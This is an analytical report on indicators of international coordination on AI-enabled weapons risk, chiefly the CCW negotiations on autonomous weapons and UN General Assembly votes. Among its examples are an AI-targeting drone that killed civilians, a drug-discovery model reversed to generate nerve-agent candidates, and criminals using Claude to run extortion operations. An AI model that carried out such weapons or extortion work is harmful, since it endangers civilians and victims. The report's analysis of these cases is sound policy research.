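# Indicators of international coordination on AI-enabled weapons risk

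## The risks, the three things measured and the tests of an indicator

AI-enabled weapons risk is the risk of harm from autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting, and AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Nobody can measure it directly, because armies and criminals keep their programmes secret and narrowly averted disasters often leave no public trace. Analysts therefore use indicators, or proxies, which are observable things that stand in for what they cannot observe. Most of the indicators in use come from four kinds of public output: treaty negotiations, national AI laws, company announcements and technical standards.

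These outputs are easy to collect and count, but how informative they are depends a good deal on the risk being assessed. A treaty on armed drones, for example, does little to stop a criminal from using a chatbot to help make a weapon.

### Five risks

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to the Ukrainian account in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards the station and its software selected the target on the final approach, reportedly after being trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. *Fully autonomous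 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

The evidence that the drones were autonomous is good, though it comes from one side. *NYT* (Meduza, 2026), which summarizes the New York Times investigation behind all these accounts, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas and flew in a group of about six without transmitting. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images and target categories. The reporters photographed modules from two other wrecks, but the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

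In AI-assisted targeting, software proposes targets and a person decides. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that states' submissions to the UN secretary-general in 2025 listed better precision and fewer errors than humans make among the advantages of military AI. The most prominent case now is the US air strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, early in the war of 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school site. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, so AI's role remained unresolved. Evidence from an earlier case does not support the claim of better precision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written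 for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the technology was introduced. That timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, but Shabibi found no evidence of a reduction either.

The best-known case for biological and chemical weapons is a 2022 laboratory exercise in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model that normally penalises toxicity and made it reward toxicity. In under six hours it produced some 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of these molecules, and making and delivering a chemical weapon is a large part of the difficulty. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the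 exercise as an example of AI opening new ways to do harm.

AI-run cyber attacks have already harmed people. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the model planned and carried out parts of the ransomware operations: it chose which data to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the threatening notes. This let a few people do work that used to need a skilled team.

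The nearest precedent for AI in nuclear command dates from 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles after its sensors picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The fear is that a state could automate the kind of judgement Petrov made, or leave the next officer too little time to make it. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on nuclear use.

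### States and private actors

Autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting and nuclear command mostly involve states. Private actors can also carry out chemical, biological and cyber attacks, usually through weapons misuse, which means using a civilian AI system, in breach of its developer's rules or the law, to help develop or use a weapon. A UN vote is some evidence of what governments will do with their armed forces, but almost none of what a ransomware gang will do. Only the police, the courts and the company running the model can stop such a gang. Company rules can restrain private actors who use the company's model, but not an army that builds its own software.

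Real cases do not always fit the division. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, says it unequivocally opposes the weaponisation of its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. The Jetson Orin is a civilian robotics part inside a state's weapon. Diplomacy handles such cases badly because the UN keeps military and civilian AI in separate processes. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were outside their remit. Two other forums have looked almost exclusively at military systems: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. An analyst who follows only the civilian or only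 the military talks will miss how AI moves between civilian and military use.

### Three things nobody can observe

The indicators stand for three things, and each output tends to bear on one more than on the others.

| What the indicator stands for | Definition | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | States changing what they do because other states do the same, beyond what each would have done alone | Treaty talks, votes, signatures, joint statements |
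| Domestic control capacity | A government's practical ability to prevent, detect and punish weapons misuse on its territory | National AI laws, and the money, staff and cases behind them |
| Private-sector response | What companies do to prevent weapons misuse, and which military uses they accept | Frontier safety frameworks, other company announcements, adoption of technical standards |

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Technical standards are the hardest to place in the table. Companies write many of them and choose whether to follow them, but a government can also write a standard into law, which makes it relevant to domestic control too.

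Each definition includes something that is hard to observe. Coordination depends on a comparison with what governments would have done otherwise. If two governments would each have kept officers in charge of nuclear launch anyway, a joint promise to do so adds no coordination, even if it is welcome. Domestic capacity is visible only when it is tested, so a country with no recorded weapons misuse may have excellent investigators or none. Outsiders see mainly what companies publish, and Boulanin and colleagues found the major companies "unevenly transparent" about how they manage risk.

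### From output to behaviour to risk

Treaty texts, laws, pledges and standards are outputs. They reduce risk only if they change somebody's behaviour and that change makes harm less likely or less severe. An indicator that measures outputs can therefore improve even if behaviour stays the same or changes in ways that do not reduce risk.

Export controls show that output does not always produce the intended behaviour. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider, the module's markings date it to March 2025, well after Western governments had imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to Russia. Nvidia denies selling the part there and says it cannot track every device through third-party resellers. Those governments would have received full marks throughout on an index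 of export-control laws. The leak does not prove that the controls had no effect, since they may have made the parts more expensive or scarcer. Testing that would require data on prices and quantities, which a list of laws does not contain.

Good behaviour may not reduce risk, even when everyone complies. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike. If he is right, the US military kept a human in control of the decision, as many proposals for governing military AI recommend, and the strike still hit a school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Good behaviour by some developers can also shift the risk to others. Small and medium-sized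 firms told the SIPRI researchers that the possible military or harmful use of their products was rarely a top priority, so a misuser whom a large laboratory turns away may be able to use a smaller firm's products instead.

Risk can also stay low for reasons that outputs do not reflect. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, yet ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists against these weapons say they have not been widely deployed. One possible reason is restraint. Another is immature technology, which would limit deployment for a much shorter time.

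### What makes an indicator good

The most basic requirement is construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to stand for. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a scheme for checking this in a 2001 article on what they call measurement validity. They distinguish four levels: the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; the systematised concept, the one definition a researcher settles on; the indicator; and the scores it yields for particular cases. Validity can be lost between each level and the next.

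The background concept "autonomous weapon", for example, can be defined broadly or narrowly. According to Meduza, both armies in Ukraine already use machine vision at scale to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it, while software that chooses the target itself is still experimental. Autonomy is a routine feature of the war if the definition includes lock-on, but is limited to a handful of cases if the software must select the target. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore report opposite trends from the same battlefield without either making a mistake.

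Adcock and Collier also describe three kinds of check. In content validation, researchers check whether the indicator covers the whole concept and nothing outside it. A count of AI laws fails this check as a measure of domestic control capacity if it includes copyright laws and leaves out funding for inspectors. Convergent validation compares the indicator with other measures of the same concept. Nomological validation tests whether the scores show a relationship that researchers already have good reason to believe in. For example, if capable governments catch more offenders, countries that score well should bring more cases, other things being equal.

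Reliability is a separate matter. It means that two people who score the same document separately arrive at the same answer. This is harder than it sounds. When CCW members agreed in November 2026 to two more years of expert talks, without settling whether the result would bind anyone, the Swiss presidency saw a "significant step forward", in the words that JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots saw a "watered-down mandate". Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

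κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 laws into binding and non-binding, each marks 80 as binding, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Chance would give an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is poor despite the 80% agreement. Even high reliability does not make an indicator good, because coders can agree perfectly on something irrelevant.

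Another test is timeliness. The CCW's expert group received a three-year mandate for 2024–26, with its final report due only at the end. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, and by early July one had killed people. Diplomatic scheduling can also produce false readings. The organisers of the third REAIM summit moved it from September 2025 to February 2026, so a yearly count of summits drops to zero for 2025 even though nobody's policy changed.

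An indicator must also remain accurate once states know they are being judged by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If an index ranks countries by the number of their AI laws, some will pass short, empty ones. The CCW's consensus rule creates a similar problem in treaty talks. Negotiators need every state to agree, and the easiest way to win over the last few is to weaken the text. Someone who scored the talks only by counting supporters would record the weakened text as a success.

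### Cheap talk, costly signals and the likelihood ratio

Much of what governments and companies publish about weapons is talk, and its value as evidence depends on how much an insincere party would lose by saying it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would seriously disadvantage an insincere party, while cheap talk is easy for sincere and insincere parties alike. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished costs that a party bears at once, such as the expense of destroying a stockpile, from those it bears only if it breaks its word, such as the embarrassment of a failed inspection.

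DJI has supplied an example of each. In November 2022 it issued a statement against weaponisation, which also denied that DJI is a "Chinese military company". A firm that wanted to lose that label would make such a statement whether or not it meant it. Earlier that year DJI had suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine, which cost it sales.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. With E for the observation (the evidence) and H for the hypothesis, it is

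P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

where P(E|H) reads "the probability of E, given H". Imagine a fishmonger with a sign in the window that reads "fresh today". If nine in ten shops with fresh fish put up such a sign, and so do nine in ten shops with old fish, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and the sign tells a shopper nothing. A queue of restaurant cooks at the door is more useful. If one forms outside six in ten good shops and one in ten bad ones, the ratio is 6, and seeing the queue multiplies the odds that the fish is fresh by six. A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis in the same way.

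An indicator discriminates between two hypotheses if it is much more likely to be seen under one than under the other, and many plausible indicators fail this test. The number of published cases of AI misuse, for example, would rise if misuse were growing, but also if companies had become better at catching it. Anthropic's report of August 2025 is strong evidence that criminals had used Claude for extortion, but it also shows that Anthropic was looking. A company with no cases to report may have users who don't misuse its models, or it may have no investigators. Unless an analyst knows how hard each company searches, the yearly total is weak evidence that misuse is rising, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

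A likelihood ratio depends on both the observation and the hypothesis, so the same act can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. A company that objects to the military use of its drones is much more likely to withdraw from two markets, as DJI did, than one that does not care. But because resellers were still in business, the ratio for the claim that fewer DJI drones reached the front is probably not much above 1.

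## Progress in the autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Readers can judge each meeting more precisely if they know how the convention works and what, if anything, its stock phrases commit states to. The press tends to call each meeting a breakthrough or a collapse.

### How the convention makes decisions

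The CCW opened for signature in 1981 and has 128 parties. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A new rule on autonomous weapons would normally become a sixth protocol.

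The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Between these meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats, and states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend. The group can do only what the parties assign it in a time-limited mandate.

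All of these bodies decide by consensus, without voting. In practice, a text passes if no party objects, even if some dislike it, so a single party can block the other 127. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, notes that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That count leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants, which mostly concerns clearing up after a war.

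### A scale for mandates

The key sentence of a mandate has a verb and an object, and together they show how far the talks are from a treaty.

| Step | What states have agreed to do | The talks on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discuss | Exchange views and perhaps make recommendations | Mandates of 2013, 2016 and 2021 |
| 2. Formulate elements | Write passages that an instrument might contain | Mandate of 2023 |
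| 3. Elaborate an instrument | Draft a whole document, whatever its legal force | Mandate of November 2026 |
| 4. Negotiate a protocol | Bargain over a binding text | Most parties wanted this in November 2026 |
| 5. Adopt | Settle the final text | Not reached |
| 6. Sign | Declare an intention to join | Not reached |
| 7. Enter into force | Accept the text as binding law | Not reached |

Step 6 matters only for a free-standing treaty, because states join a CCW protocol by notifying the UN that they consent to it, not by signing it. The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has notified the UN.

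In 2013 the parties called a meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of autonomous weapons, and three years later they set up the GGE to explore options and agree on recommendations. The group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2023 the parties moved closer to a draft by asking the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch briefing to other diplomats, called this a "carefully crafted formula". The wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so both states that wanted one and states that did not could read it their way.

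The 2021 mandate is awkward to score because it pairs a strong verb with a vague object. Under its wording, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". "Possible measures" could be almost anything, so it is better to score the object first and use the verb to separate mandates with the same object. Scoring by the verb would put the 2021 mandate on step 3 and then record a fall to step 2 in 2023, when the talks had in fact moved forward.

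The steps are numbered only to show their order. Moving from step 3 to step 4 may well be harder than everything before it, so averages and growth rates calculated from the scale are meaningless.

### How to read a draft

Since 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has worked on a rolling text, a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised after each reading. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), has five sections covering definition, existing law, prohibitions and human control, precautions before use, and accountability.

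Counting square brackets in the draft text is a poor way to measure progress. Brackets mark words that some delegation has not accepted, and two bracketed phrases side by side are usually alternatives. The December text has only one bracketed phrase, at the start of the definition, but it opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation that accepts a paragraph in March can withdraw its acceptance in September because it dislikes a different paragraph.

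The verbs in a draft matter as much as those in a mandate, because "must", "shall" and "is prohibited" express duties, while "should" expresses advice. Under the December text, using an autonomous weapon "is prohibited" if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. The text says only that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The duties therefore mostly restate existing law, and the more specific limits are recommendations.

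Qualifiers also give governments discretion, though less obviously. Developers' governments are to prevent unintended bias "as much as possible". Governments have to write new rules only "where necessary", so each can conclude that no new rules are needed.

Definitions can also narrow what a text covers. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a week in September 2025 during which delegations argued over whether an autonomous weapon is one that can "select and engage" a target or one that can "identify, select and engage" it. Some took "identify" to mean recognising an object that fits a target profile. Others took it to mean drawing up the profile, which would have put most such weapons outside the rules because people draw up their profiles. By December the text included "identify", with a note that a weapon still counts if a human sets the target's parameters. The group had also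 argued about the word "lethal" for a decade. The December text keeps it, as the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine and others wanted, but notes that a weapon used only to damage objects is still covered.

### What the September report cut

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. This was the first time the parties had agreed on a description of these weapons and on a set of measures to go with it. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

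States made concessions on human control to reach agreement. Under the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use of these weapons within "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). States were to have a human assess the legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They were also to show "due regard for ethical considerations". Another paragraph extended all the requirements to design and development.

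The adopted report still calls for human control and judgement. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, it refers only to IHL and no longer mentions ethics or design and development. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, adds that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Dropping the reference to design and development is probably the most serious of these changes, because developers decide what the software will treat as a target long before a soldier launches the weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, was reportedly trained on propane tanks.

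Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version dropped the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of them appears in the December text, so delegations must have added them in 2026 and removed them within months. Comparing only the two dated versions would not reveal either change.

The Washington Post's account is based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises it, reporting that American and Russian diplomats made many changes over about 15 hours. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Austria, which joined the consensus, told the preparatory meeting much the same, so the account does not depend only on anonymous sources and campaigners, who might exaggerate.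 Austria said that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

### Five days in November

Two proposals for step 4 were before the Seventh Review Conference when it opened in Geneva on 16 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028. His proposal set a new task but allowed 30 days in total, the same as the GGE had spent on its previous mandate.

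Delegates spent Monday on procedure. Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the opening. Once substantive discussion began, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text then changed as follows:

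| Time | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
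| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. Løvold openly favours a treaty and was reporting on a closed meeting, but his account of the ending agrees with those of the Guardian and Jurist.

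The dropped terms differed in importance. "Protocol" would have meant a document that legally binds the states that consent to it. "Prohibitions and restrictions" would have determined what kind of content the document should have. Its rejection is odd, since the CCW's full title is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. "Negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over a text. The majority gave up "protocol" in the hope of keeping "negotiate", but lost both. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no concession on the other words could have secured agreement to negotiate that night.

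The GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. At the end of the process, it is to recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, the issue that divided the conference.

### A step forward or an empty mandate

The Swiss presidency's case for a "significant step forward" is stronger than the campaigners allow. The parties have asked for an instrument, where before they had asked only for measures or elements, and the group starts from elements that Russia and the United States accepted in September. A binding protocol remains possible, and the verb "elaborate" does not rule one out. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. The Swiss also point out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty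 mandate impossible, so the realistic alternative may have been no mandate.

Critics focus on who still holds the veto. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the result "an empty agreement". Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people while armies are already using the technology. In September Austria had warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", because the disagreements are about what states want, which more discussion does not change. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and that deadline has passed.

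The Swiss account accurately records what the parties have agreed, and the talks have moved up one step. But the result is very weak evidence that binding rules will follow. Suppose a government open to a treaty would certainly accept the final wording, and a government determined to prevent one would accept it nine times in ten, because doing so concedes nothing. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so Russian and American consent barely raises the odds of a treaty.

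Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" is more informative. It would have risked little by accepting, because negotiating by consensus would have left it free to reject the outcome. A government with any interest in a treaty would probably have accepted. The missing instructions weaken this inference only slightly, because Moscow had known the date of the conference and the subject of the argument for months.

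### Whether existing law is enough

Neither Russia nor the United States argues that autonomous weapons should be outside the law. At the September preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate said that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that human control is important, and that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. He saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

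There is a serious argument against a new treaty. The law already forbids an army to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a program aims it. Several of the prohibitions in the December text repeat this general law with "LAWS" inserted. A treaty that only restates the law adds little, and one that goes further might forbid a system that would have hit fewer civilians than a tired gunner.

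Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The rule on proportionality, for example, requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but does not specify how to do so for a weapon that will choose its target an hour later. Austria added that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation. The convention's history also counts against the Russian position. Blanchard and Goussac describe the CCW as a treaty that applies two general rules, against indiscriminate attacks and against unnecessary suffering, to specific weapons. If general rules were always enough, the convention would not have needed its five protocols, including the one on blinding lasers.

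The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether autonomous weapons are different enough to need their own rules. Nobody has published the battlefield data that could settle the claim that they will reduce civilian harm.

### What consensus measures

If a_i is the highest step on the scale that state i would accept, the outcome under consensus cannot be higher than

min(a_1, a_2, …, a_128)

If 127 parties would accept step 4 and one would go no further than step 3, the result is step 3. The result would be the same if only 60 parties, or five, were ready for step 4. Support can therefore double without moving the indicator, while a change of mind by one government can move it a full step.

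The talks are therefore a poor measure of what the world wants and a better one of what the most reluctant parties will tolerate. That is useful to know because Russia and the United States are among the states with the most to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons. But an analyst who wants early warning of a change should look directly at Moscow and Washington. In June 2026 President Trump ordered that the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, which require human judgement in the use of force, be updated within 90 days. According to InternetUA, the new version had still not appeared in late September. Its wording may be a better guide to the next American position in Geneva than another round of statements there.

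The mandate and the draft text can also move in opposite directions. In 2026 the mandate rose from step 2 to step 3 while the draft lost provisions that most delegations supported. The two changes were probably connected, because the consensus rule favors weaker wording. Anyone tracking the talks should score the mandate and the strength of the draft separately, and lower the second score when the draft weakens.

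### Thirteen years in comparison

Campaigners often cite the thirteen years since the first mandate as proof of failure. Other weapons treaties seem to have taken much less time. Canada launched the negotiations on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, and states adopted the treaty the following September. The ban on cluster munitions took from February 2007 to May 2008, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons took less than four months in 2017. Government experts in the CCW began discussing blinding lasers in 1994, and the parties adopted the protocol in October 1995.

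These periods start at different points, though. Those for mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are counted from the start of negotiations, which have not begun for autonomous weapons. Less work has also been done than 13 years might imply, since the last three years included only 30 days of formal meetings in total.

The length of talks also depends on who takes part. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties banning mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, so their objections did not slow the drafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which all three later joined, took about 12 years from the first working group in 1980 to a finished text in 1992, and it depended on the end of the Cold War. By that comparison, the talks on autonomous weapons are slow but not unusual. A negotiating mandate would not guarantee success. The CCW parties agreed on a mandate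 for cluster munitions in 2007, but those talks collapsed in 2011.

### Ways around the veto

States that want faster progress can turn to the General Assembly or the REAIM summits. The General Assembly decides by vote, and since 2022 it has taken up matters that the CCW group mostly leaves aside, such as human rights law and the danger of unintended escalation. Its members have kept this work modest so far. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that supporters of a treaty did this deliberately, to keep involved a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum. The REAIM summits are further from a treaty. Their 2024 document committed participants only to more discussion and dialogue, which is step 1, and the hosts did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. Russia has said that moving the subject out of the CCW would be counterproductive.

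The convention also allows negotiations to start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the procedure under Article 8. One or more parties send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN secretary-general, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (currently 65 parties) agree, the secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW.

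The treaty text supports this description. A majority can open the negotiations, but it may not be able to finish them. Under Article 8(2), the conference adopts any new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the conference that wrote the CCW adopted it by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and argue that nothing can pass without them. To get around this, the conference could agree on different rules, or the supporters could sign their draft as a separate treaty.

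By Human Rights Watch's count, 70 parties had said by September that they supported moving to negotiations, five more than Article 8 requires for a conference. If all 70 meant it, they could hold one without the consent of Russia or the United States. Using the procedure would be strong evidence that they are serious, because each government would have to give its support in a written reply despite open opposition from both countries, a much harder step than endorsing a joint statement in Geneva. They could still be sincere if they didn't use it, since some may want a treaty only if the major military powers take part.

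## Counts of votes, signatures and stated positions

Counts of states can show how many governments would accept more than the CCW can agree by consensus. The UN records votes, summit hosts list the governments that endorse a declaration, and campaigners tally what diplomats say in meetings. By the end of 2026, the published totals of states in favour of some initiative on autonomous weapons or military AI included 45, 76, 130 and 163, which differ so much because they measure different things.

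### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice. The first vote, usually in early November, is in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 member states. The same states vote again as the full Assembly, or plenary, usually in December. Neither vote creates binding law. A state can vote yes or no, abstain, or stay away.

| Year | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Yes share | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) | Yes share |
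|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 93% | 152–4–11 | 91% |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 91% | 166–3–15 | 90% |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 92% | 164–6–7 | 93% |
| 2026 | 163 yes | – | – | – |

The shares exclude absent states. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and both 2025 results come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

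Between 2023 and 2024 the yes vote fell by three in the committee and rose by 14 in the plenary, so an analyst can report either trend by choosing the body. The plenary's 166 yes votes in 2024 were a record, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called a sign of "wide and growing" support, but higher attendance explains most of the rise. In the plenary, 167 states recorded a vote in 2023 and 184 in 2024, and the share voting yes hardly changed. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the five yes votes gained between committee and plenary in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Seven more states took part in the plenary vote than in the committee vote, so these five had probably missed the committee vote rather than changed position.

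The resolutions changed from year to year, but none started talks on a treaty. In 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report on states' views and put the subject on the next year's agenda. In 2024 it arranged two days of informal consultations in New York. In 2025 it encouraged "further exchanges" without arranging more consultations, but called on the CCW parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

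Sponsors soften a text to win votes, so the total partly reflects their drafting. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2024 resolution contains no mandate to negotiate because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots likewise blames a few "highly-militarised states" for narrowing the resolution. Attendance at the consultations is a modest test of how committed states are to what they vote for. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 166 states voted in the plenary to hold the consultations, and 96 attended. Nearly every government has a mission in New York, so attending took little effort.

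Individual states' votes are more informative than the totals. India voted no in the 2023 committee, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting, abstained in the 2024 plenary, and neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the 2025 plenary. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2024, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists it among the six opponents in 2025, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained in the 2023 committee and in both later plenaries. The plenary's yes vote fell by only two from 2024 to 2025, even though the United States, which has the largest military budget, had moved into opposition.

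The United States made the same shift on a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* notes that the United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, when the plenary adopted it by 167 to 5. The 2025 autonomous weapons resolution was not much more demanding than the 2024 one, so the change of administration in Washington is a more likely cause of the shift than the wording.

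Sponsoring a text shows slightly more commitment than voting for it, because a sponsor adds its name before it knows who will object. Lists published by Stop Killer Robots show 43 sponsoring states in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, including Austria, which led each time. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands appear only on the 2023 list. They may still support rules but prefer to write them in Geneva. Their yes votes alone would not have shown any change.

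Even official sponsorship data need checking. The UN Digital Library's entry for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, although Russia opposed the resolution and China did not support it. The sponsorship note probably belongs to another resolution, because it cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting and the Assembly adopted this one at the 52nd.

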